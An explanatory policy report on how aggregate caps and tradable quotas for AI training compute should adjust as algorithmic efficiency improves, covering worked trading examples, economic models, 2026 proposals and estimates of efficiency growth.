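# How caps on AI training compute and quota trading should adjust as algorithms become more efficient

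## What are compute caps and tradable quotas, and why does algorithmic efficiency matter?

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation AI developers may use to train their models. A government or group of governments could set a combined limit for all developers, divide it into shares called quotas, and let developers buy and sell those shares, much as power companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. No agreement of this kind is in force.

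Steady improvement in training methods complicates compute caps and quota trading. A developer today needs fewer operations than it would have two years ago to train an equally good model. If the cap stays at the same number of operations, developers can therefore build more capable models every year, and a developer whose methods improve faster than its rivals' may have quota left over to sell. No published design yet settles whether the cap should fall to compensate, how fast, by what rule and at whose expense.

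### Why limit compute?

Training a model means running a large body of data through it and adjusting its internal parameters, which takes many arithmetic operations. Researchers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the largest models need more than 10²⁵. Chip speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car travels, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

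A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before starting it. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, will carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they run for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed. The developer knows all of these inputs in advance, at least roughly, and a regulator can ask for them.

Scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error, are fairly smooth, so a developer can forecast the error before training, but it is harder to forecast what the model will be able to do. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows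 steadily. They may well be right, but that doesn't help a regulator much, because regulators usually care about whether a model can do a dangerous task or not. A rule that limits capability directly can't be applied until there is a model to test.

Governing compute also has practical advantages, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy and share the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, but large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer. The quantity of compute is easy to measure and report, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps of chip production. The paper describes, without endorsing, policies that include changing the overall pace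 of AI progress and enforcing "compute caps". It lists algorithmic and hardware progress first among the reasons why governing compute might not work.

Regulators also have to decide which operations to count, and there is no agreed standard. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns from its main body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and everything done to the model afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. A narrow definition would give developers a reason to shift work into phases that aren't counted. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that a model's training compute is a good target at all, because capability increasingly also comes from the software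 around a model and the computing power that runs it. They would regulate the large companies instead.

### Three kinds of cap

A **per-run cap** limits the compute used to train any single model. If a treaty sets the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer may train as many models as it likes, as long as each stays under that figure. Most drafts of an international AI treaty use this kind of cap. The "compute caps" in Sastry and colleagues' list would work similarly, but through hardware. They would physically limit how chips connect to one another, because it is hard to train a very large model on chips that can't be linked in large numbers.

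An **aggregate cap** limits the total compute that all parties may use in a period, for example 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, however they divide it among models.

A **cap on R&D compute** covers everything a developer spends on research and development, including small experiments and failed runs as well as final training. A regulator might allow each company 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for all of it. The case for counting experiments is that developers use them to find better algorithms. (All three figures are illustrations.)

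Only an aggregate limit can be divided into tradable quota. Under a per-run cap, if a developer trained a model at half the permitted size and sold the unused half, the buyer could train a model above the ceiling, which would defeat the cap. Under an aggregate cap, the seller's reduction offsets the buyer's extra use, so the total stays where the regulator set it. An R&D cap leaves nothing to trade if it limits each company separately, but if the regulator sets a total for all companies and lets them trade parts of it, it becomes an aggregate cap with a wider definition of what counts. Only a few texts, all from 2026, propose any form of trading.

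Quota will have a price only if the cap also binds, meaning that developers would use more compute without it. If the cap is above what they want to use, everyone has spare quota and nobody will pay for it.

An aggregate cap allows one developer to buy up quota and use it all on a single very large training run, which a per-run cap would prevent. If ten developers each hold quota for 10²⁶ FLOP, one could buy the other nine's quota and spend all 10²⁷ FLOP on one model without breaking the aggregate cap. That run would be ten times as large as any of them could have done with its own quota. A regulator worried about the most capable single model would therefore want a per-run limit as well as the aggregate one, at least if quota can be traded freely.

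### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It doubles when the same result needs half the FLOP. Write A for efficiency relative to some base year, in which A = 1, and C for the physical compute a developer uses. Effective compute, E, is then

E = A × C

E is the compute that a developer using base-year methods would have needed to get the same result. The equation is true by definition. If a result took C₀ in the base year and takes C now, then A is C₀ divided by C, and multiplying A by C gives C₀.

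Suppose a developer has a quota of 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year, so its effective compute is also 10²⁶. If its methods later become four times as efficient, the same quota gives it an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶. The regulator would have to cut the quota to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to bring effective compute back to 10²⁶. If the quota stayed the same and the developer only wanted a model as good as its old one, it could train that model with a quarter of its quota and offer the remaining 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for sale.

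According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, these gains come from using data and parameters better, improving the training algorithms, or finding new architectures (the structure of the network). Sastry and colleagues give the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of an invention that needed no more data or compute than researchers already had. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training by fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools, which takes far less compute than pre-training. A single number for A hides much of this, because a new method may help with one task and hardly at all with another.

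Better chips are different from better algorithms, although people often call both "efficiency". A dollar buys more FLOP every year, and a newer chip usually does more operations per unit of electricity. This raises C for the same money or power but does not change A. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, faster than its price fell, so training became much more expensive.

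Whether chip progress weakens a cap depends on the unit in which the regulator writes it. If the unit is FLOP, cheaper chips make it cheaper to use up the quota but do not make the quota any larger. If the unit is electricity, they do. Let W be the energy a developer may use and H the number of FLOP its chips perform per unit of energy. Then C = H × W, and

E = A × H × W

If A and H both double, a fixed electricity limit allows four times as much effective compute, while a fixed FLOP limit allows twice as much. A spending limit also loosens as the price per FLOP falls, and a limit on the number of chips loosens as chips get faster. From here on, "cap" means a cap in FLOP unless another unit is named, so algorithmic progress is the main thing that loosens it.

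### What is a cap for?

Whether a cap has to shrink as algorithms improve depends on what its makers want it to achieve, and they could have at least four goals.

| Aim | What has to stay within bounds | What happens if A doubles under a fixed FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|
| Less total compute | C | Nothing; the cap still does its job |
| A ceiling on capability | E | The ceiling doubles, and only halving the cap restores it |
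| A slower pace | The growth of E | It depends on how quickly A doubled and what pace is acceptable |
| Less energy use | Energy | Nothing directly; chips matter more |

A government might want to limit total compute itself, perhaps to keep the number of large data centers low enough for inspectors to monitor. In that case, better algorithms are no reason to change the cap. If the goal is to limit capability, they are a reason to tighten it, because any gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) that the regulator does not offset leads to more capable models.

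A constant cap on training compute can slow AI progress even if regulators never lower it, but it may not slow it enough. Effective compute grows because developers use more compute and because they use it more efficiently. If the cap binds, it stops the first source of growth but not the second.

A training cap is less effective at limiting energy use than at meeting its other aims, because it does not cover the compute used to answer users. Once a model has many users, that compute can exceed the compute used to train it by several orders of magnitude.

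### Where things stand in December 2026

Several laws and proposals already set thresholds in FLOP, rather than caps. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties, such as reporting or testing, but may continue training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, included a threshold, as does the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants lawmakers to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute with measures of capability, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Falling compute needs can make both thresholds and caps outdated,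 but the problem is worse for caps, because an outdated cap lets developers build the models it was meant to prevent, while an outdated threshold only lets some models escape the scrutiny they need.

Public debate in 2026 has focused on the pace of AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The statement contains no limit on compute, and its premise is that these tools do not exist yet. The signatories agree on little else. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, says deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers having a plan to panicking.

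Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to proposing a cap in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, including "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In an analysis of the essay, the law firm Holland & Knight says the companies might agree to limit the amount of training compute, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI, but it gives no figures. The firm also explains why companies could not set up a quota system among themselves without legal risk. US courts may treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as a restriction of output, and if its only purpose is to restrict, it is illegal whatever the safety case for it. A cap would therefore need government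 backing or a waiver of antitrust law.

The US government itself took a much smaller step that month. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House. Its four points, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, are internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. None of them limits compute. The text is fewer than 400 words long and has no legal force, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

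On November 30 Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow AI development or deployment, but neither uses compute as its measure. One is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend it, according to Mynavi News's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). The other would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

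A waiting period and a capability threshold both avoid the problem of a FLOP figure that goes out of date, but each has a drawback. A waiting period limits how often a company can take a step but not how large the step is, so the steps may get larger as algorithms improve. A capability threshold needs no correction for efficiency, but the regulator again has to test a model to find out what it can do. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research inside the company continued. Of the three kinds of cap, only a cap on R&D compute is sure to count that research.

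## What happens to total compute when an efficient developer sells its spare quota?

Under a binding cap, selling quota doesn't change total compute, which falls only if the cap is lowered. Effective compute, however, rises when a developer's methods improve, by an amount that depends on who ends up with the quota.

### A trading year, step by step

A trading scheme for compute would probably run on a yearly cycle, as carbon markets do. At the start of each year, the regulator would set the cap, say 100 units, and define which computation counts towards it. It would then allocate the units to developers, either for free or by auction.

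During the year the developers train their models and record the FLOP they use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, including work the final model did not strictly need. This matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. If the regulator counted only the second model's training, a developer could do most of its computing on the first and use little quota.

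A developer that expects to need less than its quota can sell the difference, and one that is running short can buy more. At the end of the year, each developer must show that it held a unit of quota for every unit of compute it used. If the rules allow banking, it may save unused quota for later.

A developer that uses more compute than its quota covers pays a fine. If auditors catch one overrun in four, the fine has to be more than four times the quota price to deter overruns. At three times the price, the developer would pay on average only three quarters of what the quota would have cost. By the time it is fined, the developer has already used the extra compute, so a regulator that wants the cap to hold over several years also has to deduct the overrun from the developer's next allocation.

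### An example with three companies

Suppose Companies A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of a 100-unit cap. (In formulas, A still stands for algorithmic efficiency.) All three use base-year methods, so their effective compute also totals 100.

Company A then doubles its efficiency. If it only wants a model as good as the one it had planned, it needs 25 units and can sell the other 25. Say B buys 15 and C buys 10. The three companies now use 25, 45 and 30 units, which still makes 100. Effective compute has gone up, because A gets twice as much from each unit:

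2 × 25 + 45 + 30 = 125

If A keeps its quota and uses all of it, physical compute is again 100, and effective compute is

2 × 50 + 30 + 20 = 150

Each unit that A sells therefore lowers the effective total by one unit, because A would get two units of effective compute from it and the buyer gets only one. This lasts only until B and C have copied A's methods. After that, 100 physical units give 200 effective units however the companies divide them.

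A's saving does reduce total compute in two situations. The first is when the cap is slack. If B needs no more than 30 units and C no more than 20, A finds no buyer for its 25 spare units, so total compute drops to 75 units and the price of quota falls to zero.

Banking also reduces total compute, but usually only temporarily. If A saves its 25 units, the companies use 75 this year and can use 125 next year, so the two-year total is 200, the same as without banking. The total falls permanently only if A never uses the saved units or the regulator cancels them, which amounts to lowering the cap.

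Banking also causes a problem that carbon markets don't have, because a FLOP saved for next year will probably provide more effective compute than one used now, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide remains a ton. If A's efficiency doubles again, its 25 banked units will give it 100 units of effective compute instead of 50. A regulator that cares about capability would have reason to restrict banking, or to shrink banked quota as algorithms improve.

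### Tradable permits for training and for hardware

The proposal closest to this example is *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published in February 2026 by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. Under this proposal, a regulator would use compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs. Developers would need permits, which they could trade. Auditors would make random checks, and penalties would escalate. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them.

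Unusually, the proposal includes a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. To train with 100 units of compute, a developer would need 80 permits if its multiplier were 0.8 and 125 if it were 1.25. Christoph gives no figures, so these are only illustrations. Developers would then save money by improving their safeguards, much as banks can hold less capital against safer assets.

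However, the multiplier weakens the link between permits and physical compute. Suppose the developer at 1.25 sells 25 permits to the developer at 0.8. The seller gives up 20 units of compute and the buyer gains about 31, so total compute rises although the number of permits has not changed. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 100 permits would cover 125 units. Better safeguards may justify the extra compute, but a regulator that also wanted to hold physical compute at 100 units would have to withdraw permits as multipliers fell.

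Christoph also argues that trading avoids the rigidity of rules that go out of date as technology changes. Trading does keep the division of compute up to date, since quota can move to whoever has the best use for it this year. But trading can't change the cap on total compute, so a cap of 100 units goes out of date just as fast with trading as without it.

A second proposal would cap hardware. In "Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, countries cap their production of robots and compute, auction production permits, and let holders trade them. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, production may grow fourfold a year, and permits become the "expensive binding constraint" on companies. A developer with better algorithms would need fewer new chips and could leave permits for others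 to buy, so total production would stay at the cap here too. Existing chips need no new permit, and their owners would get more out of them every year as algorithms improve.

### Bornstein and Bedi's model

The only formal model among these proposals, from Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), covers inference, the computation a trained AI system does when it answers users. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and give smaller companies a new source of income, and they fear that a cap on development would restrict research too much. Their model is still useful for thinking about training because it shows how a company decides how much quota to use and how much to sell.

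Let x be the number of FLOP a company uses in a year. The benefit it gets from them is −x^(−k), where k is a positive number. This comes from scaling laws: x^(−k) stands for the model's error, so the benefit rises towards zero as the company uses more FLOP, by less and less each time. Each FLOP costs a, for electricity, cooling and the like. Without a cap, the company chooses x to maximise

u = −x^(−k) − ax

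It keeps adding FLOP until the next one brings in exactly what it costs. One more FLOP brings in k·x^(−(k+1)). Setting this equal to a and solving for x gives the company's use without a cap:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now give the company a quota of F FLOP and let it trade at a price of b per FLOP. If y is the amount it sells (negative if it buys), it maximises

u = −x^(−k) − ax + by, where x + y may not exceed F

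Using a FLOP now costs the company a, plus the b it could have earned by selling the quota. The solution is the same as before with a + b in place of a:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) and y = F − x

For example, with k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 FLOP without a cap and 5 FLOP if quota costs 0.03. (The units are arbitrary.) The quota F does not appear in the formula for x, so the size of a company's allocation determines whether it buys or sells quota but not how much compute it uses.

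Since a + b is always larger than a, Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies provably use fewer FLOP under cap-and-trade. But the proof takes the quota price b as given, and a positive price can't last if every company wants to sell. Suppose all companies are alike and each has quota for 10 FLOP. At a price of 0.03, each wants to use 5 and sell 5, so there are no buyers. The price falls to zero, and every company goes back to using 10. If each has quota for only 5, a price of 0.03 can last because every company wants to use exactly its quota.

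More generally, any quota one company sells, another must buy, so the y's add up to zero and total use equals total quota. Total use falls in the model because the total quota is smaller than what companies want, and trading decides only how they share it. A company with a large enough quota ends up better off in the model than without the scheme by selling quota, but its income is another company's expense.

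Bornstein and Bedi would also judge companies' efficiency by their watts per FLOP, which is different from algorithmic efficiency. They would issue allowances in units of power, so more efficient chips would let a company do more computation with the same allowance, as they would under any limit on electricity. A company that finds a way to answer users with half the FLOP does not improve its watts per FLOP. It can sell the allowances it no longer needs, but because its allocation depends on how many FLOP it uses, it may get fewer allowances later.

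### When does efficiency make quota cheaper?

The model has no separate term for algorithmic efficiency, although Bornstein and Bedi suggest a larger k where a company needs fewer FLOP to reach a given error. Replacing x with effective compute, Ax, puts efficiency in directly. The benefit becomes −(Ax)^(−k), and one more FLOP is worth

k·A^(−k)·x^(−(k+1))

The value a developer places on its last FLOP falls as its efficiency, A, rises. With k = 1, doubling efficiency halves that value. The developer will then want to sell some of its quota, and the quota price will drop.

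With a different benefit function the result is the opposite. If the benefit is (Ax)^s, with s between 0 and 1, one more FLOP is worth

s·A^s·x^(s−1)

which rises with A. With s = ½, doubling efficiency makes the last FLOP worth about 41 percent more. The developer now wants to buy quota, and the price goes up.

Higher efficiency affects the value of an extra FLOP in two ways. Each FLOP does more, which raises its value, but the developer already has more effective compute, which lowers the value of any addition. If the benefit is −(Ax)^(−k), it can never rise above zero, so additions soon add little and the second effect is stronger. If the benefit is (Ax)^s, it has no upper limit and the first effect is stronger. If the benefit is log(Ax), the two effects cancel out, because one more FLOP is worth 1/x whatever A is.

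These functions give quite different trades for the three companies. The table assumes that all three were content with 50, 30 and 20 units before Company A doubled its efficiency, and that the cap still binds afterwards.

| Benefit from effective compute E | Company A's trade | Quota price | Physical total | Effective total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A wants only its old result | Sells 25 | Falls | 100 | 125 |
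| −1/E for all three | Sells about 9 | Falls | 100 | 141 |
| Logarithm of E for all three | None | Unchanged | 100 | 150 |
| Square root of E for all three | Buys about 17 | Rises | 100 | 167 |

An efficient developer may not have any spare quota to sell. If it can make good use of more effective compute, it will outbid less efficient rivals for quota, and trading will then make total effective compute higher than if everyone had kept their own quota.

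If all developers improve together, the price of quota changes even though nobody has a reason to trade. For the identical companies with a quota of 5 each, k = 1 and a = 0.01, quota costs 0.03 at first, 0.01 after efficiency doubles, and nothing after it quadruples. Any further progress makes them use less than their quota, so in this case the cap stops limiting them without any action by the regulator. With the square-root function, scaled to start from the same price, quota would instead rise to about 0.047 after the first doubling and 0.07 after the second.

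The same ambiguity appears in pollution economics. *Diffusion and adoption of advanced emission abatement technology induced by permit trading* cites theoretical work in which cleaner production raises the cost of cutting another ton when firms have already cut a lot. It also cites an estimate for sulfur dioxide in Korea in which process innovations raised that cost. Compute may well work similarly. Under a tight cap, developers have much less effective compute than they could use, so efficiency is more likely to raise the price of quota than to lower it.

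Weber and Neuhoff (2010) found that more effective innovation can raise the carbon price, because a regulator that wants to encourage innovation may lower the cap aggressively. In the compute model, if the regulator halves the cap whenever efficiency doubles, effective compute stays constant. Each FLOP does twice as much work, so the value of the last FLOP doubles under all of these functions.

### The rebound effect

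Quota becomes more expensive under the same condition that produces the strong form of the rebound effect, often called Jevons' paradox. In the 1860s the economist William Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining, Hull and Sattath (2026) set out the general rule that an efficiency gain increases total use of a resource if demand is elastic. Demand is elastic if a price cut raises the quantity people want by a larger percentage than the price fell. Economists call the resulting increase in total use backfire. If demand is inelastic, total use falls, but by less than the efficiency gain alone would suggest.

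A developer pays (a + b)/A per unit of effective compute, so doubling A halves the price. The elasticity of demand is 1/(k+1) with the first benefit function, always below 1, and 1/(1−s) with the second, always above 1. Without a cap, developers in the second case would respond to better algorithms by using more FLOP. A binding cap prevents this, so the extra demand raises the price of quota instead, which makes cheating more tempting.

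Nobody has measured this elasticity for frontier training. Hull and Sattath found three estimates for rented cloud computing. The estimate for Amazon's service in 2013 is 1.2, and two more recent ones are about 0.5 and between 0.63 and 0.94. The recent estimates suggest that backfire is not the normal case today, but people who rent cloud servers mostly run websites and databases, so their demand may be a poor guide to that of a company trying to build the best model in the world.

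Other authors expect demand to be elastic. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more compute keeps giving better results. That isn't enough to establish backfire, which depends on how fast the benefits shrink. With −(Ax)^(−k), for example, more compute always gives better results, but demand is still inelastic. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. This is better evidence, though Meta's demand would probably have grown somewhat without those gains.

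*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains why it is hard to choose between the two functions. Returns to scale diminish when measured by prediction error, which points to the first function, but they may increase when measured by economic value, because a model becomes much more useful once it can reason or write code. The paper's model gives value an exponent of 1.3 when compute and data grow together, but that figure is an assumption chosen to fit this explanation, not an estimate from sales. The second function seems more plausible for companies that compete to have the most capable model, so a regulator should be prepared for the most efficient developers to buy quota.

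### Can one developer buy up the quota for a giant run?

Trading tends to send quota to the developer that can get the most from it, which makes a single very large training run more likely. In the last row of the table, Company A ends up with about 67 units. If it spends them all on one model, that model gets 133 units of effective compute, compared with 50 before the improvement.

Concentration could go further if the value of a training run rises more than proportionally with its compute. If value scales as compute to the power of 1.3, one run of 100 units is worth about 23 percent more than two runs of 50 combined. One developer could then buy all of another's quota at a price that leaves both better off, and the market alone would not stop such purchases before a single developer held the whole cap.

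A per-run cap is the most direct remedy. With a limit of 40 units per model, Company A could buy all 100 units but would have to divide them among at least three models. The regulator would have to count upstream compute, or a developer could train up to the limit, stop, and continue training the same model in a "new" run. The level of the cap also matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposed agreements that would prohibit training above a threshold, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. If each unit in the example were 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest of these limits would let a company put the entire annual cap into one model. A per-run cap in FLOP also loosens as algorithms improve, just as the aggregate cap does, so Company A would get 80 units of effective compute out of its 40.

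The other remedy is a holding limit, a maximum share of the total quota for any one developer. With a limit of 60 percent, Company A would stop at 60 units instead of 67, and effective compute would be 160 instead of 167. The limit would have to cover banked quota and count the holdings of related companies together. It would also make it harder for a leading developer to buy quota just to keep it from its rivals. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* assumes that one company's model loses value whenever another's gets better, which would make such purchases a real danger.

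A holding limit is a weak defence against a giant run, though. Several companies could pool their quota for a joint model, and a single company might not need any extra quota. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final training run at only about 10 percent of a company's R&D compute, based on one estimate for one laboratory in one year. If the cap covers all R&D compute, a company could make its final run several times larger by giving up experiments. Calero therefore recommends a per-run cap as a backstop to limits on R&D compute, and adds that a very large run would be harder to disguise as something else. A holding limit is a useful addition for a regulator that also worries about market power.

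### FLOP that differ in the harm they do

Calero discusses cap-and-trade for AI and finds it unattractive, mostly because FLOP, unlike tons of carbon, are not interchangeable. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it, so a regulator need not care who buys the permit. A FLOP that a frontier laboratory uses for research is probably more dangerous than one a startup uses for a small model. If the startup sells its quota to the laboratory, total compute stays the same but the risk goes up.

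The market would tend to produce this kind of sale. Calero notes, in discussing taxes, that letting the highest bidder go ahead is a poor rule if the highest bidders also bring the most risk. Under a cap with trading, the highest bidders may well be the laboratories closest to dangerous capabilities, since those capabilities are often valuable too.

The capability gained per FLOP also varies within a single company. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that training OpenAI's o1 model to reason used less than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, yet each FLOP of reasoning training appears to have added far more capability than a further FLOP of pre-training would have. If a scheme counts both kinds of training toward the same quota, a developer can gain capability without buying more quota by shifting compute from pre-training to reasoning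 training.

The objection has little force against a cap meant only to limit total computation, but it is strong against a cap meant to limit capability. A per-run cap addresses only part of it, because many medium-sized runs by a leading laboratory may still be riskier than the same runs elsewhere. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and the risk multiplier partly addresses this by making riskier developers use more permits per FLOP. A regulator could go further and require more permits for reasoning training than for pre-training, or require a laboratory to buy two units from a startup for every one it uses. To set those rates, it would have to judge how dangerous each use of compute is, and the main attraction of counting FLOP was avoiding that judgment.

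## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and how well can it be measured?

Historically, the compute needed for a given result has fallen about threefold a year. Some recent estimates are much higher, and progress probably sped up in 2026. The estimates disagree partly because researchers define "a given result" differently, and partly because a new method may help a large model far more than a small one.

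### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency, A, by comparing models from different years. Most start from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A scaling law relates loss, L, to training compute, C:

L = Lmin + B × (A × C)^(−k)

Lmin is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. B and k are constants. Researchers collect the dates, compute and losses of many models, then estimate the constants and the yearly growth in A that best fit these data.

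Suppose the 2022 curve reaches a loss of 2.0 at 10²⁴ FLOP and the 2024 curve reaches it at 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers need an eighth of the compute to reach the same loss after two years, so efficiency has grown about 2.8-fold a year, or doubled every eight months.

Because k is small, a small error in measured loss produces a large error in estimated compute. If k is 0.05, a model whose loss above the minimum is 1 percent lower appears to have 22 percent more effective compute. A slightly different test text could easily produce a difference of that size.

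### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) provides the standard historical estimate. It uses more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or efficiency gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The data end before reasoning models appeared and cover only text prediction, so they miss much of what developers have improved since.

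Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got a similar figure from a measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon": the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. To find out how much of this came from compute alone, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. With γ for the slope of that line, and all growth rates in logarithms,

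growth of A = (growth of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth of C

For example, if γ is ½, a time horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year requires effective compute to grow about 11-fold. If physical compute also grows 3.3-fold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 3.3. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, but it is based on only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

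*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more estimates close to these. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) derived a rate of about threefold from the prices of open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates rest on different things. Ho and Besiroglu's team measured loss, Amodei gave an overall impression, and Gundlach's team measured the cost of running models, which can fall without any improvement in training.

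Comparisons of benchmark scores give much higher figures. Aaron Scher's 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, examines how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls after the first model reaches it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, based on Scher's post, the 2024 paper and a 2026 analysis by Ho.

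| Estimate | What stays constant | Fall in compute per year | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu's team | Loss on test text | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 8-fold (3 to 28) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5-fold | 12-fold |
| Amodei's guess | Not specified | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Scher | Capability that another model has already reached | 60-fold | 3,600-fold |

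Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the leader's output. Scher's figure may therefore be roughly right for followers but much too high for the most advanced developers. A regulator that wants to hold back the most capable model needs the rate at the frontier, while the catch-up rate matters more for keeping an existing dangerous capability away from smaller developers.

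### Gains that appear only at large scale

In a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency multiplier varies between training runs, whereas the equation E = A × C assumes it is the same for all of them. They tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. When they removed important inventions from small models, they could explain less than a factor of 10. Other inventions in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

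The team found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with the amount of compute. Including this effect, the team could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for most of it. Progress was much slower for small models, at less than 100-fold over 11 years. That is at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the 22,000-fold estimate.

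In the scaling law, an invention of this kind changes the exponent k. Suppose an old method has k = 0.05, a new one has k = 0.06, and they perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Leaving Lmin aside, the new method's advantage at C FLOP is

A = (C ÷ 10¹⁶)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C ÷ 10¹⁶)^0.2

The new method is 10 times as efficient at 10²¹ FLOP and 100 times as efficient at 10²⁶. If a regulator then cut the largest permitted run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the advantage would shrink to about 63-fold, so the developer would lose more than a factor of ten in effective compute. A startup that trains small models may have gained little from an invention that greatly helped a large laboratory.

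### Why falling prices measure something else

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A formula for a training cap should not use this number, because it measures what a user pays to run a model, which depends on the FLOP per answer, the price of each FLOP and the seller's profit margin. If chips became 1.4 times cheaper to use and competition cut prices by a third, a sixfold fall in FLOP per answer would be enough to produce a 13-fold fall in price.

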